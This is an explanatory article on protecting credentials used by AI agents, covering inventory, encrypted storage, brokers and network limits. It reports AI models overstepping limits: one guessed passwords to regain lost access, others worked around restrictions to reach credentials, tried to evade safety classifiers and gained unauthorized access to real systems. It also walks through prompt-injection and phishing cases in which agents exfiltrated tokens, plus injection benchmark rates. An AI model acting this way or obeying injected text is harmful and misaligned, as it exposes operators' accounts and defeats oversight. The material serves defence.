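# Storing credentials and isolating networks for AI agents that use external tools

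## Why credentials are at risk in an AI agent

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, often without a person approving each one. A tool is any function or outside service the agent can call, such as a shell, a database, or the programming interface (API) of a code host or payment company. Most such services require proof that the caller is authorized, so whoever runs the agent gives it a credential, such as an API key, a password, a private key or a session cookie. The secret is the confidential value inside the credential that lets its holder use it.

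Many of these credentials are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who presents them, without further proof of identity. The service therefore cannot tell the agent from someone who copied the agent's token. Copying a token takes a moment and leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice for weeks.

In a conventional program that holds a bearer token, a programmer decides in advance which requests will include it. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu et al., 2026), a survey of 128 papers on agent security, singles out agents as different because they can choose their own sequence of actions as they run, depending on what they read. Some of that material may have been written by strangers.

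### One task through the loop

A coding agent might be asked to read a bug report on the code-hosting site GitHub, fix the bug and open a pull request (a proposed change that other people review). It needs a GitHub token to do this. The agent works in a loop, and that token or another secret could appear at any stage.

1. The program assembles the context, meaning the text the model reads when it decides what to do: the operator's standing instructions, descriptions of the tools, the user's request, perhaps notes from an earlier session. A secret sits here if somebody wrote the token into the instructions or pasted it into the chat. If the model runs on another company's servers, the secret has now gone there too.
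2. The model picks a tool and writes out the call, in this case a request to read one particular bug report. Anything in the context can end up in the arguments of that call, so a token in the context can travel to any tool the agent has, including one that an outside party runs.
3. The tool makes the authenticated call. It takes the token from a file or an environment variable (a named value that the operating system hands a program at startup), puts it in a header of the web request and sends it. For that moment the secret has to exist in usable form. Other code running under the same user account can normally read the same file, and a coding agent writes and runs code all day.
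4. The result comes back into the context. Here it is the text of the bug report, which anyone on the internet may have written. Results can also bring in secrets nobody asked for, such as an error message that prints the whole request, header included, or a configuration file the model opened while hunting for the bug.
5. The loop starts again with the longer context and goes round until the model writes its answer. A secret that came in with one result stays in the context for every later step, and afterwards in the transcript and the logs. The answer itself can leak. Kim and colleagues describe replies that contain a web address built from attacker-controlled data, which leaks information as soon as the user's software fetches the address automatically.

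Only the authenticated call needs the secret. The model can decide to read a bug report or open a pull request without seeing the secret. So a credential broker, a trusted service outside the agent's sandbox (the restricted environment where the agent's code runs), can add the real secret to approved requests.

### Theft and misuse

Now suppose whoever filed the bug report added a paragraph addressed to the agent. This is prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions where the model will read them so that the agent will follow them. Security researchers call the injection indirect if the instructions are in material the agent fetches, and direct if they are in the user's own message.

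In the added paragraph, the attacker could tell the agent to find the GitHub token and send it to an outside address. The attacker can then use the stolen token from their own machine, at their own speed and with tools the agent never had. Shutting down the agent doesn't stop the attacker, because the token works until it expires or somebody revokes it. The agent's logs also don't record what the attacker does with the token.

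The paragraph could instead tell the agent to misuse the token without revealing it, for instance by copying a private repository into a public one. With this kind of misuse, the attacker never learns the secret and can act only while the agent is running, through the tools it has. But every request comes from the right machine with a valid token. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, an account of what failed in its own agents, points out that when a poisoned tool result steers an agent into exfiltration (sending data out), the log contains only a successful, authorized call.

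Security engineers call an agent in this position a confused deputy, an older term for a program that someone tricks into using its authority on their behalf. In the GitHub example, the attacker doesn't have permission to read the private repository, but the agent does, and GitHub checks the agent's permission.

Theft and misuse of a token call for different remedies. If no process in the sandbox ever holds the token, it can't be stolen from the sandbox. But the agent can still misuse it by asking for the repository to become public, and the request will go out with a valid token attached. Kim and colleagues' table of defences reflects the same distinction. It lists credential management, with a token vault as the example, against private data leakage only, and access control against leakage, unauthorized actions and the draining of resources.

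Both harms are limited by the agent's blast radius, which is engineers' term for everything a compromised agent could read, change or destroy. An agent is compromised when its actions no longer serve its operator, whatever the cause. Anthropic splits the risk of a deployment into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. It says better training and safeguards have made failures less likely, while the possible damage keeps growing as people give agents more access. Anthropic now routinely lets Claude hold enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused to do a year earlier.

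### Users, models and outsiders

An agent can be compromised through its user, the model or an outsider. The user may be malicious, but carelessness is probably more common. For example, someone may ask the agent to bypass an annoying check or run a destructive command they don't understand. No attacker is involved, and the agent can carry out the request because its credentials permit it.

The model can also overstep on its own, usually while pursuing its task. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, the test report published with the model, describes an early version that lost its login to a service during an evaluation. It tried to regain access by guessing common passwords and eventually found another way in that somebody had left open. A review of the model's training found some cases where it worked around a restriction to reach credentials it was not supposed to have. Monitoring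 of internal use found attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions in less than 0.01% of the model's responses, which could still mean up to a hundred attempts in a month with a million responses. The consequences can also reach beyond a test. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real systems at three organizations.

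According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), the September 2026 model is much less likely than its recent predecessors to act outside the boundaries its users set.

Most people think of the threat as an outside attacker. Kim and colleagues cite EchoLeak, an attack in which a malicious document inside a company email led an agent to send sensitive data to the attacker's server without any action by the user. Attackers can also hide instructions in a tool's name or description, which the model reads before it calls any tool.

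Some attacks on agents bypass the model, so its good judgement cannot stop them. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of flaws in Claude Code, its coding agent, three of which involved code that ran before the user had agreed to anything. In the most direct case, a developer downloads a repository to review it, and its settings file defines a hook, a command that runs automatically at a set moment. Claude Code read the settings during startup, before asking whether the user trusted the folder, so the attacker's command ran on the developer's machine. Such a command can generally open any credential file that the developer can open. Anthropic fixed this by having Claude Code wait to read such files until the user accepts.

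### Why the model's refusals cannot be the boundary

The model often refuses to access secrets on an attacker's behalf, but it did not refuse in a controlled exercise that Anthropic ran in February 2026.

A researcher on Anthropic's internal red team (staff who attack their own organisation's systems to find weaknesses) sent an employee a phishing email. The email looked like ordinary collaboration and asked the employee to paste a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt read like routine setup instructions, but one step told Claude to read the file where Amazon's cloud tools keep their credentials, encode the contents and send them to an outside address. The employee pasted it in. Anthropic ran the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent out the credentials in 24 of them.

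All 25 runs used the same prompt, so the 96% success rate is weak evidence of how often phishing prompts work in general, though it does rule out a fluke. According to Anthropic, its model-level defences use the user's intent as their reference point, and here the user had supplied the instruction, so a classifier had nothing anomalous to detect. The company adds that a human contractor with the same script would have done the same thing. This may slightly overstate the case, since a contractor with some security training might refuse to encode a credentials file and post it to an unknown server. But plenty would not, and a company that would not rely on a contractor to spot such a request and protect its cloud account has no better reason to rely on a model.

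After the exercise, staff shared the working prompt on the company's internal chat to discuss it, and someone pointed out that some internal agents read that chat. They then added a canary string, a distinctive marker that would show whether any agent had picked up the text.

Results on standard injection tests look far better than 24 out of 25. In May 2026, Anthropic reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 in a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan had a success rate of roughly 0.1% for a single attempt and around 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts, in which the attacker adjusts to what failed before. Newer models do better on other tests. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a zero attack success rate for browser agents running Opus 5, and the system card gives rates for several models in browser use without Anthropic's extra safeguards.

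| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Gray Swan agent benchmark, one attempt | about 0.1% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Same benchmark, 100 adaptive attempts | 5–6% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan general injection test, 15 attempts | 5.5% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | Same test, 15 attempts | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser use, extended thinking, no safeguards | 31.5% | Anthropic |
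| Claude Opus 5 | Browser use, extended thinking, no safeguards | 3.70% | Anthropic |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Browser use, extended thinking, no safeguards | 0.93% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser agents, 129 scenarios | 0% | The Decoder |

The zero apparently applies to the model with its safeguards on, because the same model let through 3.70% without them. No successes in 129 scenarios is very good at face value, but if each scenario counts as one independent trial, it is statistically compatible (at 95% confidence) with a true rate as high as 2.3%. That estimate also doesn't account for attackers looking for methods the testers did not include.

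Small success rates also add up when the attacker can retry. At a steady 0.1% per attempt, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, or about 9.5% for 100 attempts and 63% for 1,000. The reported 5–6% after 100 attempts is below 9.5%, so retrying is enough to explain the rise, and the attackers need not have learned much. Sending a thousand emails costs almost nothing, and a single success is enough if it gives the attacker a bearer token.

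These benchmark results don't contradict the February exercise, because an injection benchmark tests whether hostile text can divert the model from its task, and in the exercise the theft was part of the task.

How text reaches the model also matters in other ways. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matches or outperforms Opus 5 on every injection evaluation in the document, but is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in text that a user pastes in. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) found no figure for the size of this change. Anthropic's guide for developers, *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, advises marking pasted text as such. That should help when a user pastes a customer's email and wants a summary, but it would not have helped the phished employee, who pasted the text because it was meant as instructions.

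OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 tend in the opposite direction. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports low failure rates for attacks through the chat and higher rates for attacks through tools and outside content. The two companies' tests may not be comparable. Even so, an operator who relied on the model as the security boundary would have to retest which attacks it stops after each upgrade or change of supplier. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 also reports mixed results. The model achieved the company's best score up to then on an external test of indirect injection, but it was somewhat more willing than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorization that it could not verify.

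This is likely to continue because language models receive instructions and data as one stream of text. A model has to infer which is which from the words and any labels the developer adds. Databases once had a similar weakness, in which text that a visitor typed into a form could run as a command. Engineers largely fixed it by sending the command and the visitor's text through separate channels, a separation that language models lack. In December 2025, OpenAI conceded that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

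Requiring human approval helps less than one would hope. Claude Code users approved roughly 93% of the permission requests they saw, and Anthropic found that they paid less attention as requests accumulated. An automated mode, in which a second model reviews each action, catches about 83% of what the company calls overeager behaviour, so about one such action in six goes ahead. Both safeguards are worthwhile because they make failures rarer, but neither limits the damage a failure can do.

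### What each control does

That limit has to come from the agent's surroundings, and the available controls act at different points in the loop.

Encrypted storage protects a secret at rest, so someone who copies the disk, a backup or the code repository gets unreadable data. The protection ends once a running process has decrypted the secret. An encrypted disk would therefore not have protected the credentials in the February exercise, because Claude Code was running in the employee's own session and could open the same files as the employee.

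A credential broker protects a secret while it is in use, because the agent never holds the secret and so cannot leak it. An injected instruction can still make the agent send the broker a harmful request, which is another case of the confused deputy problem. The token's scope, the set of actions and resources it permits, then limits the damage. If the bug-fixing agent's token covers only one repository and does not permit deleting anything or changing who can see the repository, an attacker cannot do those things through the agent or with a stolen copy of the token.

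Network limits determine which outside addresses the sandbox can reach and which internal systems a compromised agent can reach. Anthropic concluded that only protections in the agent's environment could have worked in the February exercise. These protections are controls on outgoing traffic, which block the upload whatever the intent behind it, and file boundaries, which keep the cloud credentials out of the agent's reach. Even with strict limits on outgoing traffic, data can still leave through a destination that the operator has approved.

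## Finding every credential the agent can reach

An operator can't narrow, move or revoke a credential they have forgotten about, so the first step is to list every credential the agent's process can read. There are usually many more than the task needs. Security researchers use the term "ambient authority" when a program inherits all of a user's access without anyone granting each credential individually. At the software company PocketOS, an agent found a token in a file unrelated to its task.

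### Taking the inventory

A person should take the inventory using ordinary shell commands from the account the agent uses, because asking the agent to do it would put every secret it found into its context. For the same reason, commands that print names without values are better. In the bash shell, `compgen -e` lists the names of the environment variables that programs inherit, and `grep -rl` lists the files that contain a pattern without showing the matching lines.

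The keyword list that Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* also works for this search. It includes `AKIA` for Amazon Web Services (AWS) keys, `ghp_` for GitHub tokens, `sk-` for OpenAI keys, `postgres://` for database addresses and `BEGIN RSA PRIVATE KEY`. Ordinary passwords have no such prefix, so someone still has to read the files likely to contain them.

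There are eight places to search:

1. **Environment variables.** The agent inherits everything the shell had when it launched, including variables that a startup file has been setting for years.
2. **Configuration and `.env` files.** A `.env` file keeps a project's settings as plain text. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated attackers who scanned the internet for exposed `.env` files and used the cloud keys, API keys and database logins inside to break in. The search should cover old projects as well as the current one.
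3. **Cloud and SSH folders.** These include `~/.aws`, `~/.config/gcloud`, `~/.kube` and `~/.ssh`, which holds keys for logging in to remote machines. A helper program called ssh-agent (unrelated to AI agents) may also keep an unlocked key in memory, and then a process can log in with a key whose file it can't read.
4. **Git remotes.** A remote is the address of the shared copy of a repository. Some people put a token in the address to avoid typing it, and git saves it in `.git/config`.
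5. **MCP configuration.** The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting agents to tools, and an MCP server is a program that offers the tools. The configuration file lists the servers, often with each one's API key beside it.
6. **Logs.** Shell history, the agent's own transcripts and its record of approved commands all belong here.
7. **Browser sessions.** A session cookie proves that someone has already logged in, so a thief who copies it usually needs neither the password nor the second factor. Smith (2026), in *AI Coding Assistants’ Built-In Browsers Open a Path to Developer Secrets*, describes flaws in the browsers inside five coding tools, among them Cursor, Copilot and Codex, that let malicious pages steal credentials and read local files.
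8. **Saved memory.** Many agents keep notes between sessions and load them at the start of the next one, so a password that got into the notes comes back every time.

For each credential, the inventory should record the owner, the service, the permissions, the expiry date and how to revoke it. It should not record the secret itself. The last four characters are enough to tell two keys apart, and some services give each key a public identifier.

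The owner is the person who can say whether anything still depends on the credential. The permissions need checking at the service, because people tend to underestimate them. Truffle Security, which makes a secret scanner, examined publicly leaked AWS keys and could read the permissions of 1,157 of the user accounts behind them. Of those, 976 (84%) had full administrator rights. The company warns that the percentage is only a rough guide, because an administrator's key is more likely to allow the permissions check.

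Expiry and revocation matter because people often neglect them. *Leaked AWS keys* (Hill, 2026) reports that Truffle Security retested 10,616 AWS keys that had surfaced between August 2022 and August 2026, and 88% still worked. AWS had flagged and restricted 929 of the 7,590 active accounts. For 112 of those, it had used a form of the restriction that it stopped applying in 2023, so it had warned the owners at least three years earlier.

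### How a secret gets into the context and out again

The simplest way for a model to reach a secret is to open a file or list the environment variables while looking for something else. *'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, November 2026) describes a coding assistant that couldn't find its configuration file during a routine code review, so it read every environment variable on the machine and leaked live passwords. Over ten sessions, it repeatedly read whole configuration files and exposed production passwords and tokens for a human-resources system. TechRadar tagged the article with a product of the security vendor NordLayer, so the account may come from a company with something to sell.

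No attacker was involved. Listing the environment variables is a reasonable way to debug a missing setting, and many developers would do it. But a developer's output stays on the screen, whereas an agent's output goes into the context. Udinmwen's article stresses that agents lack institutional memory and ignore past warnings, so correcting the agent would probably not have helped for long, but launching it without those variables would have.

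A secret also enters the model's context when the model needs a password to write a command. From there it reaches the transcript, the logs and any outside model provider, as in the bug-report example, and it can also end up in generated code. A model with a working database password in its context may write it into a test script so that the test runs, and the next commit adds the script to the repository's history. Deleting the original `.env` file afterwards removes only one of perhaps five copies.

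### Leaks from agent skills

Chen and colleagues measured these routes most thoroughly. They studied agent skills, which are folders that people publish for other people's agents to use. A skill has a text file of instructions for the model and usually some scripts for it to run. The researchers took a snapshot of SkillsMP, a marketplace with 170,226 skills, on February 12, 2026. They randomly sampled 17,022 of the skills and then narrowed the sample in stages.

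1. They searched the instructions and the code for credential keywords and dropped the 8,343 skills with no match.
2. They looked at how each skill used the credential. In the instructions, they looked for a credential term close to a verb such as "send" or "log", and for wording typical of prompt injection or social engineering. In the code, they looked for credentials that the program printed, wrote to a file or sent over the network. This left 3,156 skills.
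3. They ran each of these in an isolated container, with Claude Code as the agent and fake credentials in the environment variables, configuration files and arguments. Every fake carried a marker unique to that skill. Each skill ran three times on an ordinary task and three times with hostile instructions in the material it processed. They kept the 1,427 that showed signs of a leak in at least two ordinary runs or one hostile run.
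4. Three reviewers compared what each skill did with what its description promised. A weather skill that sends its key to the weather service is working as intended, and for reasons like this they cleared 907.

That left 520 skills with 1,708 issues. The reviewers attributed the issues to carelessness in 437 of the skills and to malice in 83. The affected skills are 3.1% of the sample, which suggests around 5,200 in the whole marketplace. The true share is probably higher, because the researchers ran only the skills that matched a keyword, and their code analysis could not follow a secret copied from one variable to another. They also studied only one marketplace.

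The careless skills leaked in four ways:

| What the developer did | Issues | Skills affected |
|---|---|---|
| Printed or logged the credential | 1,007 | 352 |
| Wrote it into the source code, documentation or configuration | 249 | 107 |
| Passed it in a command-line argument or web address | 110 | 77 |
| Left it in shell history, temporary files, caches or git configuration | 5 | 5 |

Printing and logging account for 73.5% of the 1,371 issues in careless skills, or 59% when issues in malicious skills are included. Developers often print values while debugging and forget to remove the line. This is often harmless in an ordinary program, but an agent framework adds whatever a script prints to the agent's context. One skill for Google Workspace printed both its access token and its refresh token, which can obtain new access tokens. The researchers confirmed that an attacker could use an injected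 instruction to make the agent show both tokens in its output.

An ordinary secret scanner would miss most of these leaks, because in 76.3% of the affected skills the leak depended on the instructions and the code together. Only 20.6% had a problem in the code alone. Chen and colleagues suggest that frameworks remove recognizable credentials from printed output before it reaches the model. This filter would catch an AWS key but miss many passwords.

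They also found signs of AI assistance, such as a mention of Copilot or Claude in the commit messages, in 72% of the cases with a credential in the source. They take this as evidence that coding assistants spread the habit of putting credentials there. That may be true, but they don't report how many of the other skills show the same signs, and in 2026 that share could easily be 72% as well.

By the study's count, 466 of the 520 skills (89.6%) were exploitable during normal execution, without special privileges. "Exploitable" means that a credential reached an output where an attacker could get at it; nobody broke into a real account. "Normal" is a generous description, because according to the study's breakdown, 237 of the 520 leaked in at most one of the three ordinary runs and were included because they leaked under attack. The other 283 leaked in ordinary use. The 54 skills outside the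 89.6% are hardly safer, because their published code contained credentials that any visitor can copy without running anything.

After the researchers reported the problems, SkillsMP removed all the malicious skills. One malicious payload had spread to 330 files in 70 repositories, under 15 skill names. Developers fixed 91.6% of the cases with a credential in the source, but the deleted credentials survived in more than 50 forks, which are independent copies of a repository that don't change when the original does. A developer who publishes a secret by mistake therefore has to revoke it at the service that issued it.

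### Saved approvals and MCP settings

Sometimes the agent's own software saves a secret to disk. If the user answers a Claude Code permission request with "Yes, and don't ask again", Claude Code saves the command word for word in `.claude/settings.local.json` in the project folder. *Claude Code speichert Passwörter in Freigaben* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives the example of a developer who wants a quick look at a test database. The command includes the password, so the password is saved in the file, and from there it often ends up in the git repository.

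The security company Apiiro searched GitHub for these files in November 2026. It found 104,185 public copies, and 1,122 of them (about 1%) contained a total of 1,379 secrets, according to IT Post's *「次から聞かないで」で鍵まで保存。Claude Codeの設定ファイルから秘密情報2,539件、Apiiroが公表* (2026). InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) reports another 1,160 secrets from git history, shared settings files and chat transcripts stored in people's repositories. Apiiro didn't try any of the credentials, so nobody knows how many still worked.

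The one per cent figure is an average that includes many nearly empty files. Cornelißen reports that one in ten files larger than 8 kilobytes held a real secret, compared with fewer than one in 500 files under 500 bytes. So the risk grows with every approval and is highest for the heaviest users. A better model doesn't help, because the program saves the command whichever model wrote it. Apiiro reproduced the problem with Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1. IT Post reports that the head of Claude Code has since replied that Anthropic is considering a way to strip secrets from the file.

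The secrets are also more dangerous than average, because more than a third of the 1,379 give direct access to a database. Blanco (2026), in *Claude Code guarda comandos con credenciales en el proyecto*, counts 379 database passwords and 122 administrative keys for Supabase, a hosted database service.

MCP configuration files have a similar weakness. GitGuardian, which sells a secret scanner, counted 24,008 unique secrets in these files in its *State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* and reported that AI-related credential leaks rose 81.5% during 2025. Both figures are as cited by NHI Management Group, which publishes guidance on machine credentials.

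A scanner like GitGuardian's can count strings that look like secrets in the places it searches, and for some services it can test whether a key still works. It can't search a private laptop, and it will miss many passwords that follow no known format. Without the number of MCP files searched, we also can't tell whether the 24,008 figure means that a large or small share of them leak, whereas Apiiro's figure is a rate. The 81.5% rise is also hard to interpret, because the use of AI services grew fast in 2025 and leaks would have grown with it even if developers had been just as careful as before. Both companies sell products that address the problem they measured, which gives them an incentive to put large totals in headlines but is no reason to dismiss the counts.

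### What happens to prompts on other companies' servers

Customers can't normally see what a model provider does with their prompts. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes how the industrial security company Dragos tested this with canary credentials, which are fakes that also make good alarms because nobody has a legitimate reason to use them. Between July and November 2026, Dragos sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services, each containing a unique web address and fake credentials such as keys to an empty AWS account. When someone tried a key, Dragos knew which prompt it had come from.

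Strangers did try the keys, because attackers had broken into at least three providers, which didn't know until Dragos told them. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) describes the largest breach. Dragos had sent a couple of hundred AWS keys to one provider during a few short windows in late October, each in a single request, and the attacker stole every one of those requests. The provider had rejected some of them before any model ran, so the attacker must have been copying traffic at the point where it arrived. In some cases, the attacker was testing keys within hours, listing stored files, searching for more secrets and trying to create new users to keep access.

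On a marketplace where the cheapest seller gets the request, sellers turned on logging and read their customers' prompts without having to break in. One seller, on a home connection in France, took passwords from two prompts and tried to log in by hand. The same machine tested several of the AWS keys, including one that Dragos had sent through a different company. That company was quietly forwarding some of its traffic to the marketplace.

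Privacy settings gave less protection than their names suggest. Many providers offer Zero Data Retention, a promise not to store prompts routinely after processing them, but the attackers also took requests with that setting. Moore points out that a privacy setting doesn't help when the attacker is already inside. Dragos also found that an unnamed Chinese AI lab opened the web addresses in more than half of the prompts sent to its models, and in about two-thirds of those marked for no data collection or Zero Data Retention. In one case, 24 days after Dragos sent a prompt, somebody posted the address it contained in a workplace chat, and people in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes.

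Many of these prompts went through a gateway, a company that forwards requests to whichever provider runs the model. OpenRouter, one of the largest gateways, announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had dropped three providers and withdrawn 125 endpoints (a provider's entry points for particular models) from Zero Data Retention. It said the findings showed no breach of its own systems.

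The Chinese company MiniMax then said that its security monitoring had extracted web addresses from some forwarded requests and automatically opened some of them, but that it had found no sign of further disclosure in the requests it checked. Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax's models, nevertheless told customers to treat any secret they had sent to three of those models as exposed. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (anoni.net community, 2026) describes both notices and adds that every company along the route can read the entire prompt.

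The study doesn't show how often prompts leak, because canaries only reveal readers who act on what they read. An attacker who copied the prompts and waited would not appear in the results. The risk also depends on the route. An operator who contracts directly with one provider exposes prompts to fewer companies than one who buys from the cheapest reseller. Operators can rarely check any of this, which is a good reason to apply Atlas Cloud's advice more widely and replace any important credential that has been in a prompt.

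### An inventory for one laptop

Suppose a developer at a small online shop runs a coding agent on her laptop, mainly to fix bugs in the shop's website. She finds eight credentials that the agent can reach, most of them based on the cases above. They are listed here in the order she should deal with them.

| | Credential and where it is | Owner | Service and permissions | Expires | How to revoke it |
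|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Password in `.claude/settings.local.json`, which she has committed to the team's repository | Head of engineering | Live customer database: read and change everything | Never | Change the password in the database |
| 2 | Access key in `~/.aws` | The developer | AWS: full administrator | Never | Deactivate, then delete, in the AWS console |
| 3 | SSH key without a passphrase in `~/.ssh` | Nobody; a contractor made it and left | Old reporting server: full control | Never | Remove the matching public key from the server |
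| 4 | Token in `.git/config` | The developer | GitHub: read and write all her repositories | Never | Delete it in GitHub's settings |
| 5 | Session cookie in the browser | The developer | Company email: read and send as her | 30 days | Sign out of all sessions |
| 6 | Token in the MCP configuration | Head of engineering | Team chat: read every channel | Never | Remove the app from the chat service |
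| 7 | API key in an environment variable | Head of engineering | Model provider: run up charges | Never | Delete it in the provider's console |
| 8 | Test key in `.env` | Head of engineering | Payment company: test payments only | Never | Replace it in the company's dashboard |

The database password is the first to replace because it is no longer only on the laptop. Everyone with a copy of the repository has it, and it would stay in the git history even if the developer deleted the line now. The shop's own servers log in with the same password, so the head of engineering should create a new database user, switch the servers to it and then disable the old user, ideally the same day. The developer should also delete the saved approval and add the file to .gitignore.

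The AWS key is next. It is the most powerful item on the list, and the agent never needs it to fix the website. She should move it somewhere the agent's account can't read, but first she should search the agent's transcripts for the key's public identifier. If the identifier appears there, the agent has probably opened the file and sent the secret to the model provider too, so she should revoke the key instead of moving it.

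The SSH key has no owner and no purpose. She might delete it first, because deleting it takes two minutes and breaks nothing.

The agent uses the GitHub token to open pull requests, so she can't remove it, but she can replace it with one that covers only the shop's repository. Once she gives the agent a browser profile with no logins, it can no longer reach the email cookie. If the agent doesn't need the team chat to fix bugs, she should disconnect that MCP server and revoke its token.

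The last two can wait because the agent needs both, the test key can't move real money, and a spending limit caps what a thief could spend with the model key. She should repeat the search whenever she installs a skill or connects an MCP server. She should also repeat it every few weeks, because the file of saved approvals will start growing again.

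## Storing secrets encrypted, and what hardware modules add

The developer next has to decide where to keep the credentials that remain on her list. The usual choices are a plain file or environment variable, the operating system's keychain, a secrets manager, and a secrets manager whose master key is kept in a hardware security module (HSM). An HSM is a tamper-resistant device that uses keys internally and does not release them. These options stop different attackers, but they share the limit noted earlier, that encryption at rest no longer protects a secret once a program decrypts it for use.

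### Four places to keep a secret

| Place | Stolen disk or backup | Another user of the machine | Code running as the same user | Administrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain file | Not stopped, unless the whole disk or backup is encrypted | Stopped, if the file permissions are right | Not stopped | Not stopped |
| Environment variable | Stopped only if no file on the disk sets it | Usually stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped |
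| Keychain | Stopped, if the login password is strong | Stopped | Mostly not stopped | Slowed down |
| Secrets manager | Stopped on the agent's machine; a backup of the vault may include the master key | Stopped | Can fetch whatever the program may fetch | Can usually copy the master key |
| Secrets manager with an HSM | Stopped for the vault's backups too | Stopped | Can fetch whatever the program may fetch | Can use the master key but not copy it |

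For the secrets managers, the last column refers to an administrator of the vault. An administrator of the agent's own machine can read the memory of any program running there, so ordinary storage cannot protect a secret from that administrator once a program has fetched it.

Plain files and environment variables are still the default places to store secrets. WorkOS's *How to manage API keys, tokens, and secrets for AI agents* (2026), a guide from a company that sells a vault, says most early MCP deployments keep a long-lived API key in one of these two places. It adds that many of the secrets GitGuardian found in MCP configuration files were there because developers had followed the official documentation exactly. Full-disk encryption protects these secrets only if someone steals the laptop while it is switched off.

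A keychain, such as Keychain on a Mac or Credential Manager in Windows, encrypts each secret with a key that depends on the user's login. This helps prevent one of the leaks described earlier, because an assistant that opens every configuration file while looking for a setting won't find the password there. It protects much less against an agent that follows an attacker's instructions. On Windows and most Linux desktops, any program the user runs can generally read secrets from the unlocked keychain. A Mac checks which application is requesting the secret, but an agent with a shell can run an application that already has access. For example, GitHub's command-line tool can keep its token in the keychain, and the command `gh auth token` prints it.

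A secrets manager, such as AWS Secrets Manager or HashiCorp Vault, is a separate service that stores secrets in encrypted form, checks who is asking, and returns one secret at a time. The developer's laptop has no copy of a secret until a program asks for it, and the service logs every request. The developer can also replace a secret in one place without having to find every copy. But malicious code running under the program's account can send the same request as the program and get the secret.

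### Envelope encryption, step by step

Envelope encryption uses two layers of keys. A data key encrypts one secret, and a master key encrypts the data key. The master key is kept outside the secrets manager's server, usually in a key management service (KMS), which uses it on request. This avoids encrypting everything with a single key that would have to sit in the server's memory and would let anyone who copied it read the entire store.

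AWS uses this design in Secrets Manager. Storing a customer's GitHub token with AES-256-GCM, the most common cipher for this purpose, would work as follows.

1. The secrets manager asks the KMS for a new data key. The KMS generates 256 random bits and returns two copies, one in plain form and one encrypted under the master key.
2. The secrets manager picks a nonce, a number that it must never use twice with the same key. Here the nonce is 96 random bits.
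3. It encrypts the token with the data key and the nonce. AES, the Advanced Encryption Standard, provides the encryption. Galois/Counter Mode (GCM) also produces a tag, a kind of checksum that nobody can compute without the key. The tag covers the encrypted token and the owner's identity, although the identity itself stays readable.
4. It saves the encrypted token, the nonce, the tag and the encrypted data key in its database, and erases the plain data key from memory.

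Reading the token reverses the process.

5. A program proves who it is and asks for the token. The secrets manager checks its permissions and sends the encrypted data key to the KMS.
6. The KMS decrypts the data key with the master key and sends it back.
7. The secrets manager checks the tag. If anyone has altered the encrypted token, the nonce or the owner's identity, the check fails and the program gets an error. Otherwise the secrets manager decrypts the token, returns it and erases the data key again.

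This combination of secrecy and tamper detection is called authenticated encryption. AWS gives every version of every secret its own data key, never stores that key unencrypted, and removes it from memory as soon as possible. After the last step, the token has no such protection because it is plain text in the memory of the program that asked for it.

The tag has to include the owner's identity because some attackers can write to the database without being able to decrypt its contents. Suppose Mallory and Alice are both customers, and Mallory finds a flaw that lets him change database records. He copies Alice's encrypted token and its encrypted data key into his own record, then asks the agent to list his repositories. The secrets manager checks the tag against Mallory's identity, and decryption fails. If the tag did not include the owner's identity, the secrets manager would decrypt Alice's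 token and the agent would list her repositories.

AWS calls this extra information the encryption context in its key service, and recommends supplying one in its encryption library too. According to Flexagon's *AWS KMS --encryption-context understanding*, decryption fails unless the context matches exactly, including capitalization. A permanent customer number is therefore better than a company name, which may change. The program should take the number from the customer's login and not from the request, where Mallory could claim to be Alice. Including a version number in the context prevents an attacker from replacing Alice's current token with an old one.

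### An example with 20,000 tokens

Take a company whose agent works in its customers' email, calendars and code repositories. It stores 20,000 of their tokens.

| Item | How many | What encrypts it | Where it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's token | 20,000 | Its own data key | Vault database |
| Data key | 20,000 | The master key | Vault database, beside the token |
| Owner's identity | One per token | Nothing, but the tag covers it | Vault database |
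| Master key | 1 | The HSM protects it | Inside the KMS |

A thief who copies the database gets 20,000 encrypted tokens and 20,000 encrypted data keys, but can read none of them. Even with one unencrypted data key, the thief could read only one token.

Envelope encryption helps protect tokens because the master key never has to leave the KMS and a leaked data key exposes very little. People often justify it by saying that re-encrypting a small data key takes much less work than re-encrypting a large file. That saving hardly matters for tokens, because a GitHub token has about 40 characters and a data key has 32 bytes, so the key is nearly as long as the secret.

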